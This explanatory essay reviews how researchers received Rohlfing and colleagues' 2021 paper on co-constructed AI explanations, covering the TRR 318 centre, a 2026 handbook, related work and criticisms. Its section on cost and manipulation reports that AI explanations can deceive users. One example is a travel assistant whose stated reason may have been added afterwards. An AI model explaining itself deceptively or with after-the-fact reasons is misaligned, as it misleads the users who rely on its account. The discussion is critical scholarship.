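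Rohlfing and colleagues want explainees to help shape the explanation, which is different from changing the system. A job seeker who rewrote a course recommender's rules would find its recommendations easier to predict, but rewriting them would not explain why the original version recommended such unusual courses.

### Adaptation, information and time

People who do better after a conversation may have benefited from an explanation that adapted to them, but they may also have received more information, spent more time on it, or thought harder because they had to ask questions. None of these experiments isolates the effect of adaptation. Mindlin and colleagues made the same information available to both groups, but their system did not adapt its answers. The Explanation Navigator responded to misreadings, but its users also saw additional charts. Those charts are a more likely alternative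 explanation than extra time, because the two groups that used a chatbot in that study took about the same time overall (roughly 16 minutes).

The steered chat in the loan experiment comes closer. It offered the same types of explanation as the ordinary button chat, and people spent a little less time with it. Steering made no significant difference to trust or to how well people judged when to rely on the AI. However, the system based its steering on reasons people had given before the conversation began, which is more like the fixed user profiles that Rohlfing and colleagues criticise than like monitoring. Fichtel and colleagues did vary monitoring and scaffolding, but their model did both too inconsistently to settle the question.

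Mindlin and colleagues report that earlier work on adaptive explanations gave mixed results. They cite one study in which interactive explanations improved understanding but took longer and left people less satisfied, and another in which adaptive explanations were not consistently better than fixed ones.

A cleaner experiment would put participants in pairs. One member of each pair would receive explanations adapted to their responses, and the other would receive the same explanations in the same order and for the same length of time. Both could answer the same questions along the way, so that they put in similar effort. If the first member still understood more, adaptation would be the likely cause. Adding some wrong advice from the AI would show whether that understanding also helped people reject it.

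## How researchers have received and used the paper

By 9 April 2026, OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications, had counted 99 citations of the 2021 paper by Rohlfing and colleagues: 5 in 2021, 8 in 2022, 11 in 2023, 25 in 2024, 31 in 2025 and 19 in the first fourteen weeks of 2026. These counts do not measure whether the citing authors agree with the paper or rely on it. Part of the latest rise may come from a 30-chapter handbook that Rohlfing and four other editors published in 2026, because an index may list each chapter that cites the paper as a separate work.

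### What citing papers take from it

Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022) made the most substantial use of the 2021 paper, in a dataset presented in *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*. They started from the premise that people construct explanations together, and collected examples from which AI systems could learn to do the same. The dataset contains 65 conversations from Wired's video series *5 Levels*. In each video, an expert explains one topic to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a colleague. Five annotators labelled all 1,550 turns. Wachsmuth and Alshomary developed one set of ten labels from the 2021 paper. These labels describe what a turn contributes to the explanation, such as checking whether the listener has understood or correcting an error.

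With these labels, a program can learn to recognise monitoring, but the task is hard. The annotators' agreement on the labels was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people reading a transcript at leisure often disagree about the purpose of a turn, a system that has to decide during the conversation will probably make many mistakes. The corpus also differs from the job seeker's case, because its experts explain subjects such as origami and black holes and do not have to justify a decision about the listener.

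Other works use the paper's vocabulary. Fichtel and colleagues took their definitions of co-construction, monitoring and scaffolding from the paper. They also came closest to examining its claims critically, since their experiment could have shown that monitoring and scaffolding help people learn, but did not. Buschmeier and colleagues cite the paper in their account of comprehension and enabledness. *SHIFT* (2025), which concerns robots that explain tasks to people, refers only briefly to TRR 318, the research centre that grew out of the paper. It reports that hesitating in mid-sentence helped a robot regain a person's attention, but that no existing approach adapts such scaffolding strategies to the individual user.

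Wachsmuth and Buschmeier are among the 2021 paper's twenty authors, and Wachsmuth also worked on the Fichtel study. These works are too few to show what share of the 99 citations comes from the authors and their research centre, but it could be large, because around 60 scientists worked at the centre in its first phase.

### Stronger claims in later work

Rohlfing and colleagues wrote that a successful explanation has to take account of the recipient's level of understanding and progress, and they called co-construction the "key aspect" of everyday explanations. Wachsmuth and Alshomary attribute a broader claim to them, that explanations "can only be successful in general, if they are co-constructed". A Lego experiment cited in the 2021 paper counts against the broader claim, since builders who worked alone from a tape still got 61% of the models right.

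The research centre, TRR 318, began with the milder hypothesis that explanations are most effective when explainer and explainee construct them together, according to *TRR 318*, a project page by the Paderborn data science group DICE. Researchers can test this by comparing explanations. But when the centre started its second phase, it announced that its researchers had "demonstrated that explanations are only effective if they take into account" the recipient's perspective. This requires less than co-construction, because someone writing a leaflet can consider the reader's perspective in advance. The word "only" is still too strong, because an experiment can show that one kind of explanation works better than another but can hardly show that nothing else works.

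### A research centre and its turn to context

TRR 318, "Constructing Explainability", opened on 1 July 2021 with funding from the German Research Foundation and 21 project leaders from Paderborn and Bielefeld. One of its three research areas is called "Explanation as social practice". Researchers in the first phase built XAI systems that adapt an explanation step by step. According to TRR 318, they also found that what people need explained can change within a single interaction, which fits the paper's idea of a "moving target".

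The foundation announced on 21 November 2025 that it would renew the centre. Bielefeld University's *Renewal of TRR 318* (2025) puts the funding at around 14 million euros from January 2026 to June 2029. The new phase has 20 subprojects, including one that uses conversation analysis to study how people come to understand the answers of systems such as ChatGPT. Another tries to adapt large language models so that they recognise what a user has already understood.

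The main theme of the second phase is context, which includes people's professional roles, the norms they must follow, their tasks and their earlier interactions. Much of this belongs to the macrolevel, which the 2021 paper described but left out of its notation. According to Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2*, the centre will sort contexts into four types and build systems that work out the relevant context with the user during the conversation.

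This plan fills only part of the gap. The system can learn from a conversation that the job seeker has two children or needs a wage within a month, but it is less likely to learn of a fear of losing benefits, which people have a reason to hide. Someone would have to tell the system in advance that it is working in a job centre and what a refusal can cost there.

### The 2026 handbook

*Social explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026) is a handbook with chapters by researchers from several countries and disciplines. It grew out of a four-day meeting in Japan in September 2023. According to TRR 318's *Toward a More Social Approach to AI Research*, the editors define social explainable AI (sXAI) as systems that adapt interactively to users so that system and user can develop satisfactory explanations together. Naiseh, in *Social eXplainable AI (Social XAI)*, also uses the label,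 for an emerging field that tries to make XAI practical for the people who work with it.

Three properties of social interaction organise the handbook, and Främling, Lim and Rohlfing (2023), in *Social Explainable AI*, the report of the meeting, define them:

- *Patternedness* means that conversations follow familiar sequences, in which people take on particular roles.
- *Incrementality* means that each contribution builds on earlier ones, so that the partners can adapt to each other.
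- *Multimodality* means that people communicate through several channels, including speech, gesture and gaze.

Incrementality corresponds closely to the microlevel of the 2021 framework, and patternedness covers much of the macrolevel. At the meeting, Anna-Lisa Vollmer of Bielefeld University illustrated patterns with a parent and child reading a picture book. The parent calls for the child's attention, asks what something is, supplies the word and confirms the child's attempt. Because the routine stays the same, the child can concentrate on the new word. An AI system that always explained its recommendations in the same order might help its users similarly. Vollmer added that robot developers usually fix such patterns in advance to suit the learning algorithm, which leaves users little to shape.

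The handbook also develops the macrolevel. The 2021 paper placed Morek's five conversational "jobs" at this level, whereas the handbook's chapter on structures puts them on a middle level, between short sequences of turns and whole types of dialogue. In another chapter, *Roles and Relationships*, Hulstijn (2026) specifies a role by its expertise, responsibilities, norms and powers, and treats it as part of a *dialogue game*, a set of rules for who may make which move. A designer could use this specification to record that a job-centre adviser has the power to reduce a client's benefits. The system would then have a reason to treat the client's "okay" with caution, even if the client never mentioned that risk.

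*Interaction History in Social XAI* (Thommes, Främling and colleagues, 2026) criticises XAI research for studying single encounters as if they had no past or future. A job seeker, for example, may have followed the system's advice before, or heard from a friend that its last recommendation did not help. Either experience could affect how they receive a new explanation, however good it is. Most of the experiments on chatbots and explanation tools also tested people in a single session, so they reveal little about such effects.

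### Similar views reached separately

Two recent papers reach related conclusions without citing the 2021 paper. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that researchers still study explanations as fixed objects, even though people increasingly encounter them in conversation. Mathur and Desai want systems to treat the user as a partner whose needs change from turn to turn. Like Rohlfing and colleagues, they reject static user profiles.

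In one of their scenarios, a health app advises Margaret, who is 72, to discuss something with her doctor. When she asks why, it gives average blood pressure readings and a score for how regularly she takes her medicine. The answer is accurate, but it confuses her, and she says nothing at her next appointment. In another scenario, a student gets the same correct algebra explanation three times. She is mistaken about which term to isolate first, and the explanation never addresses that.

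The scenarios are composites, so they illustrate the problem without showing how common it is. Mathur and Desai also did not reach their view entirely independently, since they cite Miller, on whom the 2021 paper also relies, and an article co-written by Britta Wrede, one of that paper's twenty authors. Their paper is better evidence that the criticism has spread than that it is correct. It also suggests that the 2021 framework has had limited reach, since they write that the field still needs a framework or starting point for taking conversation seriously.

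Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, agree with less of the framework. They ask designers to decide who needs an explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it, and they sort the audience into developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions. Rohlfing and colleagues object to settling these questions before the conversation begins, but a designer has to make some choices in advance, including whether the system will talk to the affected person at all. Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts which heart patients will return to hospital. If the designers build the explanation for the doctor, the patient may never get one, however good the system's conversation with the doctor is.

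### Cost and manipulation

Few researchers appear to have criticised the 2021 paper directly. Most objections are to social or human-centred XAI in general, and some of the sharpest come from the authors' own circle.

Suzana Alpsancar, a project leader at TRR 318 and one of the handbook's editors, wrote the chapter *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI* (2026) with Klenk. They point out that getting a good explanation from an adaptive system takes considerable skill, which conflicts with the promise that AI saves effort. Naiseh likewise reports that people working in healthcare, media and policing question whether XAI is worth their time.

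The centre replies that social XAI reduces the burden on users because the system picks up the relevant context from the interaction. That could spare the job seeker a long questionnaire, but they would still have to hold the conversation, and chat took people a lot of extra time in the loan experiment. Computation also costs money. Dhar and colleagues note that common methods for producing charts like the job seeker's often run the model hundreds of times for one explanation. A system that computed a new explanation for every follow-up question would multiply that cost.

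A more serious objection is that explanations can manipulate users. Alpsancar and Klenk warn that interaction and humanlike behaviour can make a system seem trustworthy whether or not its explanations are good. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, go further, calling XAI research a "perfect melting pot" for deceptive explanations and demonstrating the problem in a user study. Such deception can be unintentional. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces it to technical limits, human biases and organisational priorities as well as to malice. Mathur and Desai give a harmless-looking example in which a travel assistant says it chose a destination because the user is travelling with a child. The user cannot tell whether that fact influenced the choice or was added afterwards.

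Alpsancar and Klenk see an opportunity in the same adaptivity, because skilled users with a "healthy distrust" can press the system until it gives them an explanation they can use. This does little to protect the people most at risk, who have neither the skill nor the distrust.

### Privacy, power and responsibility

A partner model can contain sensitive information. The handbook's chapter on signals of emotion covers the face, eyes, voice and circulatory system. A job centre that used all these signals could end up with a record of when a client was confused or afraid. Deleting the record after each conversation would protect the client but also remove the history that Thommes and colleagues consider important. None of the handbook's chapter titles mentions privacy, and the 2021 paper does not resolve this conflict.

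Dhar and colleagues also raise the question of power. They observe that developers get detailed explanations, while the people affected by a decision often get vague ones, with enough information to comply but too little to challenge it. They recommend that organisations document the limits of their methods, let users report misleading explanations, and keep logs of how explanations influence decisions. These measures would help the job seeker even if the system explained its decisions badly.

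Rohlfing, Alpsancar and Schulte (2026) respond to part of this problem in their chapter of the handbook, *Responsibilities in sXAI*. They expect people to treat adaptive systems as partners with roles to fulfil, and to react to these systems somewhat as they would to other people. They suggest treating an AI system as a "marginal agent", one that can bear some kinds of responsibility but not others, because its grasp of norms is limited. They borrow three kinds of responsibility from the philosopher David Shoemaker. Roughly, *attributability* concerns whether an action reflects what the agent is like, *answerability* concerns whether others can ask for the agent's reasons, and *accountability* concerns whether others can hold the agent to what it owes them.

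The distinction is useful because a recommender might meet the second standard but fail the third. It could give the job seeker accurate reasons, but it has nothing to lose if the training proves useless. Accountability has to rest with the job centre or the company that supplied the system, and calling the system a partner could make that harder to see. The EU's AI Act avoids this confusion by giving people a right to an explanation from the organisation that made the decision.

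Elena Esposito, a sociologist and another of the twenty authors, argues in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2022) that explanations do not need to reveal a system's workings. People explain themselves every day without disclosing what happens in their brains. They reformulate what they did until the other person can make sense of it, and Esposito thinks AI systems can do the same, even if the explanation differs from the process inside the algorithm.

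This is a strong reply to anyone who demands a complete description of a neural network, but it is less help to the job seeker whose age affected the recommendation. An explanation can leave out the network's millions of calculations and still be honest. If it says that age made no difference, though, changing the age in the record should not change the recommendation.
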